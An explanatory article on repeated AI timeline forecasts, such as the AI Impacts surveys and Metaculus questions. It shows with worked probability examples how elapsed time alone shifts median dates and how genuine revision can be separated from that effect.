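# Elapsed time and genuine revision in successive AI timeline forecasts

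## What changes when an AI timeline forecast is repeated?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first reach some stated level of ability, usually the ability to do all the work that people do. There is no established method for making such estimates well, so forecasters rely heavily on judgment. Researchers answer surveys, members of forecasting websites enter probabilities, and individual analysts publish numbers. Much of this forecasting is repeated, with someone asking the same question again a year or six years later and comparing the answers. Readers tend to take an earlier date as a sign that experts now expect AI sooner, and a later date as a sign that they have become more doubtful.

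That reading can be wrong, as surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, show. The group has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the researchers' combined forecasts from 2016 and 2022. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the 2022 forecast gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. At face value, HLMI had moved four years further away.

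The later 10% date in 2022 need not mean, however, that researchers had become more doubtful than in 2016, because six years had passed without HLMI. The 2016 respondents had spread their 10% over the years up to 2025, and most of those years were now over. Respondents in 2022 had to count their 10% from 2022 onward. Similarly, someone waiting for a parcel at nine o'clock may think there is a 10% chance that it will come by ten. If it hasn't come by a quarter to ten, most of that hour has gone, and the time by which she gives it a 10% chance is now later than ten, even though her opinion of the courier hasn't changed.

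### Probabilities, dates and years remaining

A full timeline forecast is a set of probabilities rather than a single date. The arrival-time distribution gives a forecaster's probability that an event first happens on each future date. Forecasters usually write it as cumulative probabilities, each of which is the chance that the event will have happened by a given date.

Suppose a forecaster writes down such probabilities on 1 January 2020 and again, for the same event, on 1 January 2030. The numbers below are invented. Each is the probability that the event will have happened by 1 January of the year at the top of its column.

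| Forecast made in | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2053 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | 19% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 2030 | 0% | 10% | 22% | 44% | 50% | 70% |

In the 2020 forecast, the 30% chance by 2040 includes the 10% chance by 2030, so the forecaster gives the event a 20% chance of happening during the 2030s. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, here 2050. The 10% date is defined the same way, and here it is 2030. Time remaining is the number of years from the forecast to the median date, here 30 years.

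This forecaster's median date of 2050 means only that they think the event is as likely to come after 2050 as before. They also leave a 27% chance that it will not have happened by 2070. A forecaster's probabilities need not reach 100% at any date. Some respondents to the AI Impacts surveys wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and the analysts recorded these answers as 100 million years.

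### Four ways to report one change

There are at least four natural ways to describe how the invented forecast changed between 2020 and 2030.

| Measure | 2020 forecast | 2030 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2050 | 2053 | 3 years later |
| Time remaining | 30 years | 23 years | 7 years shorter |
| Probability by a fixed year (2050) | 50% | 44% | 6 points lower |
| Probability within the next ten years | 10% | 22% | 12 points higher |

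The 2030 row is the 2020 row updated, with rounding, only for the fact that the event did not happen in the 2020s. A journalist who picked the median date or the probability by 2050 could write that the forecaster had become more sceptical, while one who picked the time remaining or the probability for the next ten years could write that she now saw the event as much closer. Both would have the numbers right, but they would be wrong if they meant that she had changed her mind.

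Someone drafting a treaty that expires in 2050 needs the probability by 2050, while a research funder who always plans a decade ahead needs the probability within the next ten years. When the forecast is repeated later, the fixed year stays the same but the ten-year window moves forward, in this example from a decade with little probability to one with more.

The first two measures differ only by the calendar:

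change in time remaining = change in median date − years between the forecasts

In the example, that is 3 − 10 = −7. Even if the median date never moves, the time remaining still falls by one year every year, so a headline saying that timelines have "shortened" may reflect only elapsed time.

Published accounts of the surveys use both units. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the HLMI forecast as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. The median date had gone from 2061 to 2059, a move of two years, while the time remaining had gone from 45 years to 37. The other six years of shortening were the six years between the surveys. (Small changes to code and data cleaning later turned the 2059 into 2060, so both figures are in circulation for the 2022 survey.)

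The choice between stating a forecast as a date and as time remaining matters more when the forecasts are further apart. The 2023 survey came about fourteen months after the 2022 one, and its median date for HLMI was 2047, a shift that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports as 13 years. Stating it as time remaining would add only a year or so. The difference is much larger over the whole series. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reported that the horizon shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in the latest survey, from December 2024. The time remaining therefore fell by 27 years, while the median date moved by 19, from 2061 to 2042. The other eight years are the time that passed between the two surveys.

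The published 10% dates show which way the forecast moved in each of the four forms. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029, but the distance to it shrank from nine years to seven. Researchers in 2022 gave HLMI a lower chance of arriving by 2025 than researchers had in 2016, since the 2022 forecast did not reach 10% until 2029. They also gave it a higher chance of arriving within nine years of the day they answered, since their forecast reached 10% after only seven.

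### The surveys and the Metaculus questions

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues and draws up a new list of authors for each round. The first two rounds, in 2016 and June–August 2022, covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The October 2023 and December 2024 rounds covered six venues. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and the analysis of the 2024 round, published in September 2026, used 1,580.

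Metaculus is a website where registered users forecast future events, and two of its long-running questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one, users forecast when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and in the other, the first general one. Each question defines its system by a list of tests that a single AI must pass. The list for the general system is harder and includes a physical assembly task. Users can change their forecasts on any day, so the community's median date moves continuously, whereas the surveys offer a few snapshots one to six years apart.

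AI Impacts asks respondents about years from the present rather than calendar dates, which bears directly on the choice of measure. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents to the HLMI question state the number of years until they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. The other half state the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts then convert the answers into dates, so the familiar "2047" began as a forecast of about 24 years. When some people in 2023 typed a year such as 2033 instead of a number such as 10, the analysts subtracted 2023 to make those answers consistent with the rest.

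A respondent's forecast depends heavily on which half they are in. In 2023 the people who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and those who named probabilities reached it after 34. The gap was as wide in 2022, at 29 years against 46. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight. It fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, then averages the curves into a single distribution, the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment calls. This matters for comparisons over time because a change in the method could move the date without any respondent changing their mind, as the small revision from 2059 to 2060 shows.

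### What counts as arrival

A repeated forecast can be compared with the earlier one only if both concern the same event. AI Impacts uses two definitions of human-level performance, one based on tasks and the other on occupations.

HLMI, the definition based on tasks, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. The instructions also include "Think feasibility, not adoption", so machines that met this standard would count even if nobody used them. Respondents are also asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". HLMI forecasts therefore exclude the chance that a war or another catastrophe halts research, so they may be earlier than the same people's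 unconditional expectations.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined in terms of occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for jobs where being human is an advantage in itself and the same emphasis on feasibility. FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built" that meet this standard. The FAOL question doesn't include the instruction about scientific activity. Respondents also answer a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before the question about all occupations.

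In 2023 the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two events sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but suggest that it may be the wording, the missing instruction, or the exercise of thinking through specific jobs first. The gap of almost seventy years is larger than any change in either date from one survey to the next. Comparing an HLMI date from one year with a FAOL date from another would therefore be a serious mistake, and the same caution applies to comparing an HLMI date with a Metaculus date, where the event is a list of tests. When AI Impacts announced that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades" between 2022 and 2023, the range was wide because it covered both definitions, with a drop of 13 years for HLMI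 and 48 for FAOL.

### How much did the old forecast already imply?

When a forecast is repeated with the same definition of the event, the old forecast may already imply some of the change. If the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet, her median date and her 10% date can move later but never earlier.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the 10% date for HLMI moved four years later. Waiting alone would move it in that direction, so the shift may involve little or no new doubt about AI. The median date moved from 2061 to 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) describes this as "only one year earlier". But six years without HLMI should have pushed the median date beyond 2061, so something other than waiting must have pulled it back by more than a year, whether new evidence, a different set of respondents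 or noise in the answers. The four-year shift may therefore contain less genuine revision than the one-year shift.

How far the forecast dates should have moved depends on how much probability the 2016 respondents had placed on HLMI arriving between 2016 and 2022. If they thought it was almost impossible before 2022, they learned almost nothing from its absence, and their dates should hardly have moved. If they had placed much of the first 10% of their probability on those six years, the date by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance should have moved several years later, even if they hadn't changed their minds.

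## What did the earlier forecast imply if AI had not arrived?

The carried-forward forecast is the earlier forecast recalculated for a later date, assuming only that AI has not yet arrived. Calculating it means removing the probabilities for the years that have passed and scaling up the rest to total 100%. The difference between the earlier forecast and the carried-forward forecast is the elapsed-time effect, which is how far waiting alone should have moved the forecast. Any difference between the carried-forward forecast and the new one is revision.

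Write F(t) for the probability, in the earlier forecast, that the event will have happened by date t, and write s for the later day. The earlier forecast gave a probability of 1 − F(s) to the event not having happened by s, and a probability of F(t) − F(s) to the event happening after s but by t. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of arrival by t for someone who knows that nothing had happened by s:

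carried-forward probability by t = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The invented forecast of 2020 in the previous section gave the event a 10% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2040. Carried forward to 2030, the chance by 2040 is 20 / 90, or 22%, as in the table's second row. To find the new median date, set the carried-forward probability to one half and solve:

F(new median date) = F(s) + ½(1 − F(s))

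In the invented forecast this is 10% + 45% = 55%, a level that the 2020 forecast reached in 2053.

Life insurers use the same rule. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* explains that to price a one-year policy for a 37-year-old woman, an actuary needs the chance that she will reach 38 given that she has reached 37. Her chance at birth of reaching 38 is not relevant.

### Why waiting alone cannot bring a date forward

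The previous section stated this rule without proof. The proof is short and covers every level of probability, not only the median.

Let q be any level, such as 10% or 50%, and let the q date be the earliest date by which a forecast reaches that level. In the earlier forecast, it is the date on which F first reaches q. In the carried-forward forecast, it is the date on which F first reaches a different target:

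F(s) + q(1 − F(s)) = q + (1 − q)F(s)

The right-hand side is q plus an amount that cannot be negative, so the target has gone up or stayed the same. F is a cumulative probability and never falls, which means that it cannot reach a higher level before it reaches a lower one. The q date therefore moves later or stays put. It stays put if the forecaster gave the event no chance of happening before s. (It can also stay put if she placed so much probability on a single day that F jumps past both targets at once.)

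A similar argument shows that waiting cannot raise the probability of arrival by a fixed year. The carried-forward chance of still having no AI at date t is (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(s)), which is at least 1 − F(t) because the denominator is at most one. Both results hold however the forecaster spread her probability across dates.

A median date can also disappear if the forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine waiting for a bus from 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance the route is still running, in which case the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. At 11:30 the median arrival time is 11:55. If no bus has come by 11:45, the chance that it will come at all has fallen to 43%, so there is no longer any time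 by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. The chance that it will come in the next five minutes, however, has risen from 10% to 14%.

People find this calculation hard. None of the 61 students gave a correct set of numbers for the bus or for an equivalent problem about searching a desk. In about two-thirds of their answers, they held some probability constant, for example by saying that the bus still had a 60% chance of coming because that was the figure at the start.

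### Three forecasts with the same median

The proof shows the direction of the elapsed-time effect but not its size, which depends on how the forecaster spread her probability over the years. Suppose three forecasters each put the median date 20 years away, and five years then pass without AI.

- The constant-hazard forecaster thinks that AI, if it has not yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any coming year.
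- The uniform forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next 40 years.
- The log-normal forecaster thinks that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5. She gives roughly a two-thirds chance to a wait of between 4.5 and 90 years, so she allows for both an early surprise and a very long delay.

All the figures below come from applying the formula to these invented forecasts.

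| | Constant hazard | Uniform | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability of arrival in the first five years | 15.9% | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Original median date | year 20 | year 20 | year 20 |
| Carried-forward median date | year 25 | year 22.5 | year 28 |
| Move in the median date | 5 years later | 2.5 years later | 8 years later |
| Time remaining after five years | 20 years | 17.5 years | 23 years |
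| Carried-forward probability of arrival by year 20 | 40.5% | 42.9% | 39.2% |

If all three forecasters now wrote "another 20 years", only the constant-hazard forecaster would be repeating her old view.

After the wait, F must reach 50% plus half the probability that the forecaster had placed on the elapsed years, instead of 50%. For the uniform forecaster, this raises the required level by 6.25 percentage points. Her F rises by 2.5 points a year, so her median moves two and a half years later. The log-normal forecaster had placed more probability on the first five years, so her required level rises by 8.9 points. Her F rises by only about 1.1 points a year after the old median date, so her median moves eight years later. A median moves much later when the forecaster had put a lot of probability on the elapsed years and little on the years just after the old median.

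The 10% date moves by 5 years for the constant-hazard forecaster, 4.5 for the uniform forecaster and 4.7 for the log-normal forecaster. These shifts are similar because each old 10% date was three or four years out and had already passed. The 90% date moves by 5 years for the constant-hazard forecaster, half a year for the uniform forecaster and 24 years for the log-normal forecaster. A comparison of 90% dates from two surveys therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the distant future, where forecasters have the least evidence.

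### Rising, constant and falling hazard rates

The hazard rate gives a more general way to understand these results. It is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened so far. It is calculated as the rate at which F is rising divided by 1 − F.

Engineers use the same quantity to describe how components age. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* explains that a fuse that does not weaken with use has a constant hazard rate, because it blows only when there is a power surge. Such a fuse is as good as new after five years. A candle made to burn for about five hours has a rising hazard rate, because after four hours it is much closer to going out than a new candle.

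A forecaster's median is the date when her probability of arrival reaches 50%. This happens when the hazard rate, added up from the day of the forecast, reaches about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The constant-hazard forecaster has a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year, so reaching that total takes 20 years, whenever she starts counting. As long as AI has not arrived, her median stays 20 years away.

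The uniform forecaster has a deadline, and her hazard rate is one divided by the number of years left before it. The rate starts at 2.5% a year and rises to 2.9% after five years and 5% after twenty. Because she faces higher rates from year five than she did from year zero, she needs only 17.5 more years to reach a 50% chance of AI arriving. The log-normal forecaster's hazard rate is about 4.2% a year at year five but falls to 2.7% by year twenty and 1.9% by year forty, so she needs 23 more years to reach the same chance.

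When the hazard rate is rising, the median date moves later by less than the time that has passed, so the time remaining shrinks. When it is constant, the median date moves by exactly the time that has passed. When it is falling, the median date moves by more, so the time remaining grows even though the only bad news about AI is that it has not arrived. Reliability theory has a matching result for averages. If a component's failure rate rises with age, its average remaining life falls. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) includes this result in a summary of known relationships.

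The type of curve alone does not determine which case applies. Sweet (1990) pointed out in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* that a log-normal hazard rate always starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines very slowly towards zero. For the log-normal forecaster above, the peak comes before the end of the third year, so nearly all of her forecast lies on the declining side. If she were more confident about the timing, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.5, her hazard rate would still be rising at year 20. Five years without AI would then move her median date by less than two weeks, because she would have given AI almost no chance of arriving that soon.

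### Learning from non-arrival

So far the forecasters have behaved as if they knew the hazard rate, which nobody does for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to build, with a 10% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 1% chance each year. Her chance for the coming year is 5.5%. If ten years then pass without AI, her probability that it is easy drops from 50% to 28%, because the chance of waiting that long was only 35% if AI was easy, against 90% if it was hard. Her chance for the next year drops to 3.5%. Each hypothesis has a constant hazard rate, but her own hazard rate has fallen because she has learned about the difficulty of the problem.

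The conditioning formula already accounts for what ten years of failure have taught her, so moving her dates back further would count the same evidence twice. Her original forecast was already a mixture of the two hypotheses, and it gave AI a 37.3% chance of arriving within ten years and a 39.5% chance within eleven. For the eleventh year, the formula gives 2.2 / 62.7, or 3.5%, the same answer she reached by reconsidering the hypotheses.

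*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases a forecast on this kind of learning. It estimates how likely AGI should seem to someone who knows little more than how long people have been trying to build it. The simplest version treats every year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a guess at that chance and lowers it after each failure, more slowly if she held the guess more firmly. With the firmness Davidson prefers, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 a year lowers her estimate to 1 in 150 after fifty years of failure.

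In this example, the forecaster's median is initially 99 years away. After fifty years without AGI, it is 149 years away, so the median date has moved 100 years later. Applying the conditioning formula to her original distribution gives the same date. Had she been certain that the chance was 1 in 100 every year, the median date would have moved by only fifty years. The extra fifty years come from learning, but they still belong to the elapsed-time effect because she learned only from the absence of AGI. Davidson remarks that one could start from the distribution over arrival times, without discussing attempts or updating.

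The formula leaves out everything else a forecaster might learn while waiting. Someone who followed AI from 2016 to 2022 saw new systems, larger budgets and faster chips, and any effect of these on her forecast counts as revision. The distinction between elapsed time and revision is easy to blur when attempts are measured in research effort or computing power instead of years, as in some versions Davidson tries. A forecaster using one of these versions would update on how much effort went in between the two dates. If effort grew faster than she had expected, that growth is new information beyond the fact that AGI has not arrived.

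Which of the shapes above suits AI is debatable. Davidson objects to a uniform spread unless the forecaster can name a date by which AGI will probably exist, because otherwise the end of the range is arbitrary. A constant hazard rate oddly implies that even thousands of years of failed effort should not make anyone more pessimistic about the next year. When Davidson models AGI as needing several separate achievements, the hazard rate starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. This seems the most natural pattern for a research project, since AGI was surely less likely to appear in the field's first year than in its fifteenth. But it doesn't show whether the hazard rate in a forecast made in 2016 was still climbing or had already started to decline.

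In the examples above, the same 20-year median moved by anywhere from two weeks to eight years, so a published median date isn't enough to calculate the elapsed-time effect. Knowing the 10% date as well helps a good deal, because it limits how much probability the forecaster could have placed on the years that have since passed.

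## How is genuine revision calculated?

Once the earlier forecast has been carried forward, any change between two forecasts splits into two parts:

total change = (carried-forward − earlier) + (new − carried-forward)

The first bracket is the elapsed-time effect and the second is the revision. The equation always holds because the carried-forward forecast is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose a forecaster with a constant hazard rate gives a median date of 2040 in 2020. By 2025 AI has not arrived, and she now gives a median date of 2037. A constant hazard rate keeps the median 20 years away, so her old forecast carried forward to 2025 has a median of 2045. In years:

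−3 = (2045 − 2040) + (2037 − 2045) = 5 − 8

If her forecast had stayed the same number of years away, her published date would have moved five years later, to 2045. It moved three years earlier instead, so she revised her forecast by eight years.

### The same revision in different units

The next table splits the change in four ways. The last two rows assume that her new forecast also has a constant hazard rate, now with a median 12 years away.

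| Measure | 2020 forecast | Carried forward to 2025 | New forecast in 2025 | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2040 | 2045 | 2037 | −3 years | +5 years | −8 years |
| Time remaining | 20 years | 20 years | 12 years | −8 years | 0 | −8 years |
| Probability by 2035 | 40.5% | 29.3% | 43.9% | +3.4 points | −11.2 points | +14.6 points |
| Probability within the next ten years | 29.3% | 29.3% | 43.9% | +14.6 points | 0 | +14.6 points |

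The total change and the elapsed-time effect depend on whether she states her forecast as a date or as time remaining, but the revision is eight years either way. The carried-forward forecast and the new forecast both describe the future as seen from 2025, so converting their medians to time remaining subtracts 2025 from both and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The two probability rows also agree, because in 2025 "by 2035" and "within the next ten years" mean the same thing.

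A revision in years and a revision in percentage points are different quantities, and neither describes the whole forecast. For example, a forecaster who becomes more confident that AI will arrive around 2040 might move her 10% date later and her 90% date earlier without changing her median.

All three terms in the equation must use the same measure. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, several newspapers broke this rule when they reported that the group had pushed back its dates. They compared the year the group had earlier considered most likely with a later median. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. For the log-normal forecaster in the previous section, the median was 20 years away, but the most likely moment of arrival was only about two years away. Comparing that moment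 with a later median would show a delay of many years even if her forecast had not changed.

### Why subtracting the calendar years goes wrong

One shortcut is to subtract the years that have passed from the drop in the time remaining. The forecaster's time remaining fell from 20 years to 12, a drop of eight. Five years passed between the forecasts, so five of the eight seem to be due to elapsed time, which leaves a revision of three years.

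That subtraction gives only the raw change in the median date. If we treat this change as the revision, we assume that the old median should have stayed at 2040. That would be right only if the forecaster had given AI no chance of arriving between 2020 and 2025, but she had given it a 15.9% chance.

The shortcut can even get the direction of the revision wrong. If her new median were 2043, the shortcut would suggest that she had moved her forecast three years later, but her new median would be two years earlier than the carried-forward median of 2045.

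The opposite shortcut, which assumes that every forecast should move one year later for each year that passes, works only when the hazard rate is constant. If each of the three forecasters in the previous section now gave a date three years earlier than her original median, the constant-hazard forecaster would have revised by 8 years, the uniform forecaster by 5.5 and the log-normal forecaster by 11. Any error in the carried-forward date causes an error of the same size in the calculated revision.

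Elapsed time alone never moves a forecast date earlier. So when a published date moves earlier, the genuine revision is at least as large as the move, whatever the shape of the old forecast. If the date moves later, a reader who doesn't know that shape can't tell whether the revision was toward an earlier or a later date.

A forecaster can therefore revise a forecast without changing its median date. AI Futures Project lists the medians for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, has given since 2018. His median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Unless he had ruled out AGI arriving between those dates, he must have revised his forecast towards an earlier date. If his earlier forecast assumed a constant hazard rate, the revision would be about two years. It would be smaller if he had thought arrival before 2025 very unlikely.

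The change in a median's calendar date is close to the genuine revision when the forecaster had put little probability on the elapsed years. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra described her 2020 median of about 2050 for transformative AI as "30 years from posting, 28 years from now". Her new median was about 2040, and her probability of arrival by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. Suppose her 2020 forecast spread the 15% evenly over the years to 2036, and its cumulative probability then rose by 2.5 points a year until a little after 2050. She would have put less than 2% on the first two years, and their passing without transformative AI would have moved her median about five months later. Her genuine revision would then be about ten and a half years, close to the ten-year change in the date. Her probability of arrival by 2036 would have fallen to 13.4% over the same two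 years, so her revision to 35% would be nearly 22 points instead of 20.

Some of that revision may be noise. Cotra says that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days or with different framings. The equation counts any change that elapsed time does not explain as revision, so it cannot separate these fluctuations from learning.

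### Why the old forecast goes forward

Carrying the new forecast back to 2020 and comparing it with the old one there doesn't work, because the new forecast doesn't include a number required for the calculation.

Carrying the new forecast back would mean restoring the probability on the years that have passed, and a forecast made in 2025 contains no information about how likely AI was to arrive between 2020 and 2025. The forecaster knows that it did not arrive, so she now gives those years a probability of zero. Write p for the chance that someone with her new views would have given to those years in 2020, and G(t) for her new probability of arrival by date t. The carried-back forecast for any date after 2025 would be:

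p + (1 − p)G(t)

Every value of p below 100% fits the new forecast equally well, because removing the first five years and scaling up the rest always gives G. But the choice of p changes the answer, as the example of the same constant-hazard forecaster shows.

| Assumed chance of arrival in 2020–2025 | Median of the new forecast, carried back to 2020 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2037 |
| 15.9%, taken from her old forecast | 2034 |
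| 25.1%, from applying her new hazard rate to the earlier years | 2032 |

Compared with her old median of 2040, these give revisions of three, six and eight years. The eight-year revision matches the forward calculation only because both of her forecasts have constant hazard rates. If someone recorded the whole distribution, the old forecast contains everything needed to carry it forward. Asking her in 2025 what she now thinks the chance had been would add a further judgment, made after she knew the outcome.

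### What a coherent forecaster expects of her next forecast

A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the rules of probability and she changes them only by conditioning on what she learns. Before a coherent forecaster learns anything new, her carried-forward probability is the average of the probabilities she might give next, assuming AI has not arrived by then.

To see why, take the chance of arrival by 2040. In 2020 the forecaster can list the different things she might have learned by 2025 in a world still without AI. Write wᵢ for the probability of the i-th possibility, given no arrival, and qᵢ for the probability of arrival by 2040 that she would then give. The ordinary rule for combining cases gives:

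carried-forward probability by 2040 = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

The right-hand side is the average of her possible new forecasts, so her expected revision is zero. A particular revision can still be large, but if she expected to revise upward on average, she should already have raised her probability.

If AI has not arrived by 2025, the constant-hazard forecaster's probability of arrival by 2040 falls from its 2020 value of 50% to 40.5%. In 2020 she gave a 15.9% chance to AI arriving by 2025, in which case the probability would have become 100%. The average over both cases is 15.9% × 100% + 84.1% × 40.5% = 50%, so she expected no decline on average. Anyone still forecasting AI's arrival is necessarily in the case where it has not arrived, and comparing the new probability with 40.5% instead of 50% corrects for this.

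This property requires a connection between the forecaster's earlier and later beliefs, and it is not obvious that there must be one. In *Temporal coherence*, a set of lecture slides on Bayesian statistics, Goldstein explains that a conditional probability is the fair price today for a bet that is called off if the condition fails. A person need not hold that same probability later, since she may have had an insight that she could not foresee. Goldstein therefore assumes that if someone knows she will prefer one penalty to another tomorrow, she should not strictly prefer the other today. From this he derives that her later judgment equals the earlier conditional one plus a remainder whose expected value is zero in each of the cases she will be able to distinguish. Here the cases are that AI has arrived and that it has not, and the remainder is the revision.

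Goldstein describes his assumption as a weak principle that will often seem reasonable, and says it isn't a requirement of rationality. Philosophers discuss a closely related principle called Reflection, roughly that a person's probability today should equal the probability she expects to have later. Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that this principle faces many apparent counterexamples. For instance, a forecaster who knows she gets carried away at conferences may expect to give a higher probability after next week's conference without thinking she should raise it now. A nonzero average revision therefore shows a departure from this ideal of coherence, but not what caused it.

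### Why the property fails for median dates

Median dates do not average out in this way. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2075. Her median is 2035, the first date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Tomorrow she will learn which date is right. Almost no time passes, so the elapsed-time effect is zero and any change in her median is revision.

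Tomorrow her median will be 2035 with a probability of 60% and 2075 with a probability of 40%. Its expected value is:

0.6 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2075 = 2051

She is coherent, even though she expects her median to move 16 years later. Her probability of arrival by 2050 still satisfies the property. It is 60% today and will be either 100% or 0% tomorrow, so its expected value tomorrow is also 60%.

Today's median does not depend on how far away the later possibility is. Moving the 40% from 2075 to the year 3000 would leave today's median at 2035 but raise the expected value of tomorrow's median to 2421. The general point is familiar in econometrics, and *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017) explains that the law of iterated expectations, by which today's average equals the average of tomorrow's averages, does not hold for quantiles such as the median.

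The bias can also go the other way. If a forecaster puts 40% on 2035 and 60% on 2075, today's median is 2075. Tomorrow's median will either stay there or move to 2035, and its expected value is 2059. Someone who followed many such forecasters would see their medians either stay put or move earlier, and might wrongly conclude that they had all been too slow to notice progress. This matters for any test of whether a run of shortenings shows a bias.

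Using the mean arrival date instead of the median would restore the property, but the mean is hardly usable for AI because it depends on the most distant dates, and some forecasters think AI may never arrive. If an analyst recorded "never" as 100 million years, as AI Impacts does, a 1% chance of "never" would add a million years to the mean.

Another advantage of testing probabilities is that they always lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that this fixed scale limits how much a coherent person's probability is likely to move over time. They find no such limit when a person reports only the expected value of some quantity. Repeated swings in the expected value between 0.01 and 0.99 would be rare if the quantity could only be 0 or 1, but could be common if it ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. A series of median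 dates has the same scale problem, in addition to its bias. A ten-year move might be very unusual for a forecaster who is sure AI will arrive within twenty years, but routine for one who thinks it could take centuries.

Tests of forecasters should therefore use probabilities, such as the chance of arrival by 2040, and compare each new probability with the carried-forward one. Dates are still useful for presenting the results, because most readers find "eight years earlier" easier to grasp than "15 points higher".

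### When expected capabilities fail to appear

Forecasters may have expected some lesser capability to appear before AI itself. If it doesn't appear, its absence is also evidence, and any change that evidence makes to the forecast counts as genuine revision.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so her overall chance is 50%. She gives it no chance of arriving before 2025. She also thinks a robot that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has an 80% chance of appearing by 2025 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

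By 2025 there is no such robot. She never expected AI itself by then, so the elapsed-time effect is zero and her carried-forward probability for 2040 is still 50%. The robot's absence lowers her probability of fast progress from 50% to 20%, which lowers her probability of AI by 2040 to 32%, a revision of −18 points. Had the robot appeared, her probability would have risen to 68%, a revision of +18 points. In 2020 she thought the robot was as likely as not to appear by 2025, so the two possible revisions averaged zero, as they should for a coherent forecaster.

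She had worked all this out in 2020, so her old views implied the drop to 32% just as they implied the elapsed-time effect. But if that kept the drop from counting as revision, a perfectly coherent forecaster would never revise at all, because her earlier views imply a response to every piece of evidence. Separating AI's own non-arrival from all other evidence is partly a convention. It is practical because anyone can calculate the elapsed-time effect from the published arrival-time distribution, while the effect of a missing robot depends on probabilities that forecasters seldom publish. AI's non-arrival is also evidence that all forecasters still waiting for AI share, whatever else they have noticed.

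How much a missing capability matters depends on how strongly the forecaster expected it by now. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of AI milestones with their forecast dates. An AI that could explain its choice of moves in a computer game was forecast for 2026 but came in 2022, which was a surprise. An AI-written song good enough for the US Top 40 was also forecast for 2026 and had not appeared when the magazine published the table. Its absence was at most weak evidence of slow progress, because the forecast date was still in the future.

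Kokotajlo's more recent forecasts show how slower progress than expected can contribute to a revision. Between January 2025 and January 2026, his median for AGI moved from 2027 to December 2030, or about three and a half years later if "2027" means the middle of that year. With a constant hazard rate, elapsed time would account for one year of that move. Even the wide log-normal curve from the previous section, rescaled to his median of two and a half years, would account for only about 1.7 years. On either assumption, at least about half of the move was revision. Kokotajlo explained in November 2025 that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", his group's published account of how AI might develop. In February he had also said that a colleague's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work had persuaded him to move from 2027 to 2028.

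Forecasters can also revise a forecast because they corrected a mistake, even if no new AI system has appeared or failed to appear. Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model.

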